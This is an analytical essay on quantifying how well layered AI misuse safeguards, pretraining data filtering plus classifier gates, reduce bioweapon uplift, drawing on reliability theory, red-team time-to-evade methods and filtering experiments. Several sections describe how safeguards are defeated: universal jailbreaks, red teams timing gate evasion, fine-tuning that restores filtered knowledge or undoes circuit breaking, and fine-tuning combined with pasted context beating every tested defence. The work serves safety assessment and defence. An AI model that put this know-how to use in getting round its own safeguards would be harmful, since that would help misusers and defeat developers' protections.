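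One mistaken idea can disable two protections, as happened on an Airbus A340 in 2005. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever was rated healthier, but that one could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but its warnings were ignored unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a mistake about how to judge a computer's health.

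They handle shared doubts with a third number, C, the assessor's probability that some such mistake affects both channels. If it does, they assume the worst, which is that the complex channel always fails and the simple one is imperfect. The bound becomes:

**chance of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB**

PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB if there is no shared mistake. For a well-engineered reactor system, Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in a thousand for PA and one in a hundred for PB. These give a bound of about two in 100,000, half of which comes from C. They concede that C limits what anyone can claim, because improving either channel does not reduce it. British nuclear guidance recommends never claiming less than one in 100,000 for faults that several channels share.

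So small a C would be hard to justify for an AI service. With PA at 0.05 and PB at 0.3, a C of 1 percent gives a bound of about 2.5 percent, compared with 6 percent for the gate alone with the same C. With a C of 10 percent, the figures are about 11 and 15 percent. Removal still helps, but most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the developer has misunderstood the threat. A separate team with its own threat model might reduce that risk more than a better filter would.

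An assessor may be unable to say how far the two doubts overlap. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, derived bounds that need only separate beliefs about each channel, at the price of more pessimistic results. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of them as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that pA is below 0.05 and 90 percent confident that pB is below 0.3. The doubts are 5 and 10 percent, so the assessor can be at least 85 percent confident that the joint failure rate is below 1.5 percent. This works because the conclusion can be wrong only if at least one of the two beliefs is wrong, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the doubts, however closely they are linked. (Being 90 percent confident about a probability sounds odd. It helps to think of pB as the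 share of models that the same removal process would leave imperfect, if the developer could repeat it many times.)

This is less useful to a regulator who wants an average risk, because it doesn't limit how high the risk could be in the other 15 percent of cases. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the assessor is 95 percent confident that one channel's failure rate is below one in 100,000, and 95 percent confident that the other channel has less than a one in a hundred chance of not being quasi-perfect. The best bound on the average failure rate is still about 5 percent, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails. If the assessor is also certain that the two figures are no higher than one in a thousand and one in ten, respectively, the bound drops to about five in a million. Ruling out the worst cases can therefore matter more than narrowing the central estimate.

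Some engineers avoid these complications by arguing that each channel's estimate is already pessimistic, so multiplying the estimates must be safe. Zhao and colleagues reject this argument for pairs of ordinary failure rates, because nobody can tell whether the pessimism in each rate is enough to offset the correlation between the failures. They accept a similar argument for pA and pB, because if both numbers are certainly too high, then so is their product.

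### Two arguments for one claim

A developer can also combine arguments instead of layers. It might support a claim that the joint failure rate is below 1 percent with both a report that testers attacked the assembled system without success and an audit of the training data. Engineers call this a two-legged argument. If one leg is mistaken, the other is meant to still support the claim.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) calculates how much confidence a second leg can add to an argument. In its example, one leg is a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification, which settles the matter if the specification is right. The example assumes a 10 percent chance that the specification is wrong, so the proof alone gives 90 percent confidence. The other leg is testing, which leaves 10 percent doubt even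 if the tests are representative, and there is a 10 percent chance that they are not. Testing alone therefore gives 81 percent confidence. If the two assumptions are independent, the claim is false only if both legs fail, which has a probability of at most 0.1 × 0.19, or 1.9 percent, so confidence rises to 98.1 percent.

If the two assumptions were always wrong together, the same formula would give 90 percent, no more than the proof alone. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some overlap. An assessor who learned that the tests were unrepresentative might reasonably doubt the specification too, since both mistakes suggest that the engineers don't understand the problem. A similar overlap would arise if an AI developer's testers and data auditors worked from the same list of dangerous topics.

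Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of the same kind of argument. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which ones depend directly on which others. The quantities are:

- the system's true failure rate
- whether the specification is correct
- whether the test oracle, the method of deciding if a test has been passed, is correct
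- the result of the verification, which checks the system against its specification
- the result of the tests.

A mistake in the specification makes a faulty system more likely and can also make a faulty oracle more likely. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle will never report a failure. They also assume, less realistically, that the tests perfectly represent real use.

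The claim is that the system fails at most once in a thousand uses. In one of their examples, successful verification alone leaves 12 percent doubt, as do 4,602 tests without a failure, but together they leave 4.5 percent. The example is favourable because the probability that the specification and the oracle are both wrong is 10 percent, when independence would make it 17.5 percent. With independent doubts, the same formula leaves about 7 percent doubt, and with a 25 percent probability that both are wrong, it leaves about 9 percent. The second leg still helps in these cases, but much less.

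Adding a second leg can even reduce confidence. In another example, the assessor starts out 80 percent confident in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6 percent, and testing alone, with 10,006 tests and no failures, would raise it to 99.96 percent. With both, confidence is 96.7 percent, lower than with testing alone.

This happens because the assessor initially thought there was only about a 1 percent chance that the system had no faults, and that a faulty system would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. A pass is therefore surprising, and means that either the system is flawless or the specification is wrong and anything would have passed. The assessor's probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.03 percent to nearly 4 percent. The assessor also believes that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, in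 which case the 10,006 successful tests provide very little evidence.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the numbers behind this example look implausible, and they leave open whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce the effect. But something similar could happen with knowledge removal. Suppose a capable model scores no better than chance on an exam about hazardous biology. An assessor who doubted that removal could work so well might suspect that the exam is flawed. If the people who wrote the exam also wrote the test requests for the gate, the assessor would have reason to trust the gate's results less too. The developer could reduce the problem by showing that an unfiltered model does well on the same exam.

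### Confidence in a whole safety case

A safety case contains many more than two pieces of evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in such a case. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks the main claim into smaller ones, to a published template for an inability claim about cyberattacks. The assessor assigns a probability to each of the smallest claims, then combines these probabilities step by step to reach one for the main claim.

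One study examined part of a safety case, which supports the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer must detect the attack within a day, revise its safety case within five more, and shut the model down within another. Each of these three steps needs evidence and a reason to trust that evidence, and a further assumption links the steps, making seven components. With illustrative probabilities between 60 and 90 percent for each component, multiplying them gives about 17 percent confidence in the claim. The more cautious method of adding up the doubts gives zero. To reach 95 percent by either method, the assessor would need to be about 99.3 percent sure of every component.

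Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such confidence about a frontier model, and the fragment is only a small part of a full case. They also criticise both methods for treating every component as essential, which gives a developer a lower score for writing a more thorough case with more components. Multiplication also assumes the components are independent, although detecting attacks and shutting the model down might depend on the same staff and budget.

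John Rushby, who had worked on the two-channel proof, also co-authored Assurance 2.0. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), he and Robin Bloomfield no longer recommend either method for general use, and instead choose a formula according to how the smaller claims support the larger one. If three claims have confidence levels of 90, 85 and 80 percent, the combined figure can be anywhere from 55 to 99.7 percent. The lowest figure comes from adding the doubts of 10, 15 and 20 percent. The highest comes from multiplying them, which applies if the claims are independent and each removes doubts that the others leave.

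The new method does not help with the example from Barrett and colleagues, because detection, revision and shutdown have to happen in sequence, and the assessor's estimates for the later steps already assume that the earlier ones succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore find that it is exactly right to multiply the three estimates of 48, 81 and 56 percent. This gives about 22 percent, before allowing for the assumption that links the steps.

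When a safety case rests on both knowledge removal and a gate, either layer can prevent harm without the other. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that the gate misses at most 5 percent of hazardous requests, and 90 percent confident that the model can usefully answer at most 5 percent of them. If either belief is correct, at most 5 percent of hazardous requests will both get past the gate and receive a useful answer. The assessor can therefore be at least 95 percent confident in that limit, and 99.5 percent confident if errors in the two beliefs are independent.

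Bloomfield and Rushby would multiply the higher figure by the assessor's confidence that the two arguments are independent and sufficiently different. If that confidence is 90 percent, the result is about 89.5 percent, which is lower than for the gate alone and seems too harsh. They also offer a more cautious formula for claims whose independence is in doubt, which takes the higher of the two confidence levels, here 95 percent.

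The developer might prefer to multiply the two failure rates and claim a joint failure rate of at most 0.25 percent. That requires both beliefs to be correct and the failures not to be positively correlated. Adding the doubts about the two beliefs leaves at least 85 percent confidence that both are correct, before any allowance for correlation between the failures. The same evidence supports a much more modest claim with considerably higher confidence.

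## Estimating the combined risk from the effort an attacker needs

A failure rate describes single requests, but someone trying to build a weapon would work for weeks or months and could spend part of that time looking for ways past the gate. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure safeguards by the time an attacker must spend getting past them, and convert that time into a yearly risk. The developer in their hypothetical example can't claim that its assistant is unable to help, because the assistant is capable, and the developer doesn't use knowledge removal. Adding removal to the calculation is fairly simple, and both layers can then be measured in the same units.

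### From timed attacks to a yearly risk

Experts on the threat first write hazardous requests that cover each stage of one route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards never see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. A red team, which the developer pays to attack its system, then tries to get the requests answered. Its members can reword requests, split them up or start with the easiest ones.

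For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. It then combines these curves and extends them beyond the length of the test to get E(r), the time an attacker must spend on evasion to have r requests fulfilled.

The developer also needs curves that show a novice's chance of success after a given number of hours. Experts estimate one for a world without the assistant and another for the assistant with no safeguards. The developer can then calculate the curve for the protected assistant. If a novice makes Q requests an hour, r requests take r/Q hours without safeguards. With safeguards they take E(r) hours longer and leave the novice equally far along:

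**chance after r/Q + E(r) hours with safeguards = chance after r/Q hours without them**

For example, an attacker who spends 200 hours on useful work and 150 on evasion has the same chance of success after those 350 hours as a user of the unprotected assistant has after 200.

People differ in how long they will persist, so experts also estimate how many would give up after a month, a year and so on. Averaging the curve over those people gives the average chance of success, and then:

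**yearly risk = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success**

The developer repeats this for the world without the assistant and subtracts the result. The difference is the assistant's uplift. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the unprotected assistant's curve, which must be a slip, because the definitions around it call for the other one.)

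### Adding removal to the calculation

Knowledge removal lowers the success curve because a filtered model's answers help the attacker less. The gate increases the hours an attacker needs to reach the same chance of success, whether or not the model is filtered. To combine the two effects, the developer starts with the filtered model's curve without the gate and adds the time needed to evade the gate to the hours on that curve.

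All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose three quarters of attackers will spend 200 hours each and the rest 600, an average of 300. Each 100 hours of work adds one percentage point to the chance of success with an unfiltered model, 0.4 points with a filtered model, and 0.1 points with no assistant. Attackers must spend an hour evading the gate for every hour of useful work.

| | Useful hours (average) | Points gained per 100 useful hours | Average chance of success | Uplift |
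|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 0.1 | 0.3% | |
| Neither layer | 300 | 1 | 3.0% | 2.7 points |
| Removal only | 300 | 0.4 | 1.2% | 0.9 points |
| Gate only | 150 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| Both layers | 150 | 0.4 | 0.6% | 0.3 points |

With ten attempts a year, the two layers together would cut the expected number of successes due to the assistant from 0.27 to 0.03.

Removal alone leaves 33 percent of the original uplift, and the gate alone leaves 44 percent. Together they leave 11 percent, which is less than the 15 percent given by multiplying those two figures. The chances of success do multiply exactly here, since 3.0 × 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.6. The uplift percentages don't, because calculating uplift means subtracting the 0.3 points that would exist without the assistant, and this removes a larger share of a smaller number.

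Removal also reduces how strong the gate has to be. To bring the uplift to zero, the gate would have to make an attacker spend nine hours on evasion for each useful hour if the model is unfiltered, but only three if it is filtered. If evasion takes longer than this, the formula gives a lower chance of success than working alone. A sensible attacker would then stop using the assistant, so the developer should count the uplift as zero.

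### When the layers do less than multiply

The output classifier may miss more of a filtered model's answers, which would make the gate easier to evade. Suppose the attacker then spends half an hour on evasion for each useful hour, instead of a full hour. The attacker gets 200 useful hours on average, the uplift rises to 0.5 points, and the layers together leave 19 percent of the original uplift, which is worse than the 15 percent estimated by multiplying. The gate could also become harder to evade if poor answers force an attacker to ask more follow-up questions, since each one gives the gate another chance to catch something.

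The combined risk also depends on how long attackers persist. Suppose each layer takes an attacker 200 hours to overcome, and they only have to do it once. For the gate, this is the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. For removal, it is the time needed to collect the missing material. Once the attacker supplies that material, the filtered model is as useful as an unfiltered one. Overcoming either layer takes all the time the less patient attackers have, so they get nothing from the assistant. The patient ones have 400 useful hours left with one layer and 200 with two.

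Either layer alone now leaves an uplift of 0.85 points, or 31 percent of the original. Multiplying the two fractions gives 10 percent, but the two layers together leave 13 percent. This is because an attacker who is willing to make the effort to get past one layer is more likely than average to be willing to do so for the other. Differences between attackers have the same effect here as differences between inputs have in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

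If the number of attackers still at work fell by the same fraction every hour, the effects of one-off effort requirements on risk would multiply exactly, before subtracting the risk without the assistant. An attacker who had already spent 200 hours would then be just as likely to spend 200 more as a new attacker would be to spend their first 200. Real attackers probably include both casual and determined people, so multiplying will tend to overstate how much two such requirements reduce risk. The distribution of effort that attackers are willing to spend is also very hard to observe, and Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for it.

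Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse took experts 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes an improvement of this kind, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Seven hours is still very little compared with a project that takes months. Added once to the project in the example, it would lower the average chance of success from 3 percent to 2.93 percent. A gate that experts can get past in a day therefore has to reduce risk mostly in other ways, such as by delaying novices far longer, getting accounts banned, or giving the developer a chance to fix each weakness soon after it is found.

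### Counting removal exactly once

The choice of baseline for a filtered model affects both the success curve and the marks for the red team's answers. Clymer and colleagues define the unprotected assistant as the system before any safeguards, but a filtered model has no such earlier version. For each measurement, the developer could use either the filtered model with its gate off or an unfiltered model.

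In the example with both layers in place, the correct uplift is 0.3 points. Suppose a typical answer from the filtered model is worth 0.4 of one from the unfiltered model, and that two and a half such answers are worth one from the unfiltered model.

| Success curve comes from | Answers graded against | Estimated uplift | Credit for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Filtered model | 0.3 points | Counted once |
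| Unfiltered model | Filtered model | 1.2 points | Missing |
| Filtered model | Unfiltered model | 0.04 points | Counted twice |
| Unfiltered model | Unfiltered model | 0.56 points | Counted once, cautiously |

A developer could easily end up in the second row by reusing a capability study of an older, unfiltered model. The estimate would then be the same as for the gate alone, as if removal had done nothing.

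The third row is the dangerous one because it counts the effect of removal twice. The success curve already reflects the filtered model's weaker answers. Marking those answers down as well makes each fulfilled request appear to take two and a half hours of evasion instead of one, which lowers the estimate to a seventh of its correct value.

The last row is too high because E(r) includes time spent on evasion but not the extra hours an attacker would spend working through weaker answers. The top row gives the right total, but a developer would also need an estimate for the unfiltered model to tell a regulator how much of the reduction came from removal.

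This problem can arise with real evaluations. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that deliberately removing some training data had somewhat lowered its model's capabilities. The model's scores already reflect that removal, so lowering a success curve built from them to account for it would count the effect twice. Anthropic adds that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning, so the same scores could be too low for a safety argument that covers theft of the weights.

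The world without the assistant is also a baseline, and it includes other companies' models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattack requests by trying random combinations of known techniques. In July 2026 the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They note that an attacker stopped by one model could try another. If a poorly protected rival raised the baseline in the example from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, the gate alone would bring the uplift to zero and removal would appear worthless. Every developer could make this argument against removal by citing other developers' models.

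Baselines also change over time. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks includes a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would be serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. In its risk report, Anthropic assesses both the risk its models add to that from other developers and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A safety case that did the same would not look stronger just because a competitor was careless.

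### What the red team can and cannot measure

In this method, the red team tests most safeguards together, including refusals, both classifiers and the regular fixing of weaknesses. Account bans are not enforced, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts. AISI's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical.

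The red team should attack the filtered model behind its own gate, rather than assess knowledge removal and the gate separately, because the time attackers need to evade a gate on another model might not apply to this one.

Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more skilled on average than novice attackers and at least as well equipped. Its members earn bonuses for success and hold no shares in the company. Skill can make a large difference. When Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on Grok 4.5, 63 were universal jailbreaks for at least one kind of threat. Of 500 combinations put together with expert guidance, 385 were. The tests left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

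One rule probably undervalues removal because it lets red-teamers submit an answer every five minutes and learn its score, whereas a real novice might act on a wrong answer and lose weeks. Clymer and colleagues considered penalizing wrong submissions for this reason, but chose the more cautious option of no penalty. If a filtered model tends to give confident wrong answers, the results will therefore understate the benefit of filtering.

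The method covers novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend at least two weeks on an attempt. Clymer and colleagues assume that these attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and that extra requests on the same day would not help them much. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. The assumption of identical requests seems least likely to hold for a filtered model, because an attacker who gets a useless answer will ask something else or paste a paper into the prompt.

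The method also depends on how quickly the developer reacts. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves the developer enough time to respond. But Clymer and colleagues say the one-month deadline is arbitrary and the approach does not suit harms an attacker could cause within days.

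Removal could reduce the harm from a slow response. The simulation assumes that once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like one without safeguards. A filtered model would still lack some of the knowledge in that case. Suppose the threshold in the example is an uplift of one percentage point. If the gate failed completely, the uplift with the filtered model would rise from 0.3 to 0.9 points and stay below the threshold. With the unfiltered model, it would rise from 1.2 points, already above the threshold, to 2.7. This advantage would shrink if attackers learned to supply the missing material.

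Gates can also fail because nobody turned them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. The safety case that Clymer and colleagues outline includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Knowledge removal doesn't need such a claim as long as the developer keeps serving the model that had the knowledge removed.

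The same safety case includes a claim that the assistant cannot raise the risk above the threshold by any route other than the one the developer has modelled. AISI expects that arguments based on safeguards will usually still need some inability claims. Knowledge removal could support the claim about other routes even if it is too incomplete to support an inability claim about the modelled route.

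### How others have used and criticised the approach

Anthropic's risk report contains similar reasoning about effort but not the calculation. The company expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work across many questions without making the answers worse. In its limited testing, many jailbreaks did make the answers worse, often much worse. Anthropic also says that jailbreaks it learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, which is a reason for caution about assuming a one-month response. It calls the resulting risk "very low but not negligible" and gives no figure. In May 2025, it had written that a quantitative target for the robustness of its safeguards was difficult to identify.

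In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) discuss the work of Clymer and colleagues among attempts to put numbers into safety cases. They raise the same two problems as the earlier study of a cyberattack safety case: the need for near-certainty about every smaller claim and the assumption of independence. They concede that the first partly affects their own method. Their method also starts from the risk without AI, but it separately estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage, with a range for each.

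A more specific weakness of the effort method is that it holds the number of attempts fixed, so the assistant can affect risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A helpful assistant might also encourage more people to try. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes that sufficiently capable AI would double the share of capable science graduates who attempt to make a virus. If the assistant doubled the ten yearly attempts in the example to twenty, the expected number of extra successes with both layers in place would rise from 0.03 to 0.09. The method would also miss any deterrent effect the layers might have.

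Righetti's results also show how uncertain the inputs are. He estimates that, without safeguards, AI that taught laboratory skills and helped plan attacks would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. His 90 percent ranges are 0.02 to 1.4 percent for the first figure and 0.15 to 13 percent for the second. A developer that subtracted the first from the second could not be very confident that the difference was below a small threshold.

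The comparison between the four conditions is more robust. If the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same in all four, they cancel out when the developer calculates what share of the uplift each layer removes. The success curves do not cancel, and better evidence about them would help most. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on measuring uplift directly, in studies with people.

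Existing trials provide only part of a curve. In one that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet, and every plan contained critical failures. The trial measured the quality of a plan after two days, but the method requires the chance of completing a project that lasts months. A longer trial on a harmless substitute task could compare a group using a filtered model with a group using an otherwise identical unfiltered one. This would measure more directly how much removal lowers the curve.

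## Experiments on models with hazardous knowledge removed

The calculations so far use invented figures for a filtered model behind a gate. Measuring the real figures would require sending hazardous requests to such a system and counting how many get past the gate and receive a useful answer. No published experiment appears to have done this. Existing experiments test removal alone or combine it with other training that does some of what a gate does.

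### The experiment nobody seems to have run

*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) describes the system closest in design to one that combines knowledge removal with classifier gates. It filters training data, trains a model to refuse, checks requests and answers, and runs an automated attacker against the result. But Meng and Zhang tested the data filter only by counting the records it removed. The narrowest of three keyword lists removed 0.46 percent of records from a collection of coronavirus papers, the middle one removed 21 percent, and the broadest removed 70 percent. They do not report training a model on the remaining records. They used their gate with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an existing model with its knowledge intact, after giving it refusal training.

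With the gate in place, refusal training cut the share of successful attacks from 59.7 to 3.0 percent. This result is for the combined system, which did not include knowledge removal. Meng and Zhang also tested the gate on 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts. It missed 12 harmful prompts and blocked 2 harmless ones with the middle keyword list, and missed 8 and blocked 13 with the broadest list.

The data filter and the gate use the same three keyword lists, so a gap in the lists could cause both to fail. Meng and Zhang's results also suggest that a gate's performance depends on the model behind it. After refusal training, the output check blocked 5 percent of prompts, down from 25 percent, while the input check blocked 40 percent, up from 15 percent. Some of this difference may have come from changes to the gate, because the system turns successful attacks into new blocking rules.

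The missing experiment could be small. O'Brien and colleagues have released both filtered and unfiltered models, so a research team could put the same gate around each, send them the same thousand hazardous requests and have experts grade the answers. A gate that missed 5 percent would let through about 50 requests. Suppose the filtered model could answer 20 percent of all the requests. It would then give about 10 useful answers to those 50 if its failures and the gate's were independent, and about 36 if they had a correlation of 0.3. A sample of 50 is enough to distinguish these two outcomes. The team would first have to train the models to hold a conversation, since the released versions have had no such training.

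### How much knowledge filtering removes

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each one on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the last 50 billion from a smaller dataset with more instructional and specialist text. The models had the same design and amount of training, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect differences in the data.

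The stronger filter used only the list of hazardous terms. It removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main training set and 9.4 percent from the final one. The weaker filter treated the main set the same way, but in the final stage it passed suspicious documents to a classifier and removed only 5 percent. Even using the classifier at both stages would have added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

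O'Brien and colleagues modified the WMDP-Bio exam to measure what the models still knew, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, called a cloze test, that hides the choices from the model and compares the probability it gives to each answer separately.

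*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study by Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from the wider WMDP benchmark. They describe the models only as medium-sized. In all these tests, guessing would score 25 percent.

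| Study and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share of above-chance score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, multiple choice, stronger filter | 43.0% | 35.4% | 58% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, multiple choice, weaker filter | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, cloze, stronger filter | 36.3% | 24.4% | None |
| O'Brien and colleagues, cloze, weaker filter | 36.3% | 26.8% | 16% |
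| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 67% |

Filtering looks either nearly complete or only half effective, depending on the form of the question. Recognising a correct answer in a list takes less knowledge than producing one, so the cloze test is arguably closer to what a misuser needs. The weaker filter's better multiple-choice score is probably noise, since the 1.4-point gap is smaller than the standard error of an 868-question test.

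Neither study found much damage to other abilities. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 44.9 percent, their weakly filtered model 44.8 percent and their strongly filtered model 43.2 percent. Chen and colleagues paid particular attention to ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects most at risk from a filter that removes too much. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant drop in those subjects or in prose, code or mathematics.

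These exam scores give a poor estimate of removal's failure rate, because the unfiltered model could answer so few of the questions to begin with. As a rough calculation, suppose that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random. The unfiltered model's score of 43 percent then means that it could answer 24 percent of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model's 34 percent means that it could answer 12 percent. A frontier model might be able to answer most of the questions before filtering, and these experiments cannot show whether filtering would cut that share in half, to 12 percent, or to some other level.

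Some evidence also suggests that the exam measures things other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of their filter by fine-tuning the filtered models on hazardous papers that another model had rewritten to contain false facts, but this often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that exposure to text that merely resembled biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

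Chen and colleagues ran into a different measurement problem. They compared several classifiers on synthetic documents using the F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best, a large model following a written prompt, scored 0.96, and a smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when they added the best classifier as a second check on the smaller one's decisions, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones. A gate that does well on synthetic requests could also do poorly on real ones.

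The chosen filter, the smaller trained classifier, uses a method Anthropic developed for its gates, in which a written "constitution" sets out what counts as harmful. Reusing that work is sensible, but using one constitution for both layers would give them the same blind spots. Even with this filter, the model kept two thirds of its above-chance score, and Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering.

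### Training the knowledge back in

An attacker with a copy of the weights can try to teach the model what the filter left out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the papers they had drawn their list of hazardous terms from. They trained each model on the whole set twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They found that scores rose for every model, but the filtered ones still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one.

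Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing, was much easier to undo than filtering. Scores returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of the same training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no hazardous biology in them undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. This supports the view that filtering prevents knowledge from forming, whereas circuit breaking mostly hides it.

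Still, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of that length would cost about $50 in computing time, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. They treat the run as a full reversal even though the filtered models had not quite caught up, so the true cost may be somewhat higher. The training text could cost far more than the computing, though nobody knows how good it has to be. Building the WMDP benchmark and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000, and an attacker would need material that is more dangerous and harder to judge.

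Other experiments make filtering look much less durable. Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest filtered model needed only 0.1 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When they added suppression during training, it needed 2.09 million. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares filtering with an unlearning method in models of 1.8 billion parameters. The lost ability was only 1.5 times as hard to restore after deleting whole documents as after unlearning, but 13 times as hard after deleting individual words and phrases. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues report that their document filter outlasted earlier methods by more than a factor of ten.

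The results may differ partly because the studies define recovery differently. In the experiments on medical text, a model has recovered when it predicts the next word as well as an unfiltered model does. It could do this largely by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers without learning many facts, but it would be harder to pass an exam on specific facts that way. A claim that filtering resists a given amount of fine-tuning therefore means little unless the developer also says how it tested for recovery.

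The protection is even weaker when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, with and without proteins from viruses. For their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, restoring the lost ability took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning the filtered model on harmless data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, also closed 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model in predictions about viral proteins. The filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles might therefore not extend to harmless text on a closely related subject.

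For a hosted model, these attacks matter only if someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers fine-tune it.

### Supplied context and circuit breaking

But any user can paste a document into a prompt. To test the effect of this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert should be able to answer from memory, but a layperson would need the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. The small gap may mean that background knowledge helps even when the answer is in the prompt.

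This was an easy reading test, since each prompt included a passage that stated the answer and contained nothing misleading. The result shows that filtering does not stop a model from understanding hazardous text, but not that a filtered model could adapt a procedure to different equipment or explain why an experiment had failed. Those abilities would be more useful to someone who already had the paper.

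Filtered models that were also trained with circuit breaking, however, failed to answer the questions correctly even when given the abstract. This is because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous biology, whether the model learned it in training or a user supplied it.

The two methods also complemented each other against other attacks. Filtering worked better against prompts that a computer had optimised to defeat the model, and circuit breaking worked better when the prompt began with 16 worked examples. Models with both methods resisted the worked examples. They also did better when attackers altered the models' activations directly, which requires access to the weights.

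No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied context. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking that would have stopped the model from using the supplied text. That text then provides the knowledge that the filter removed, which fine-tuning alone would not have restored.

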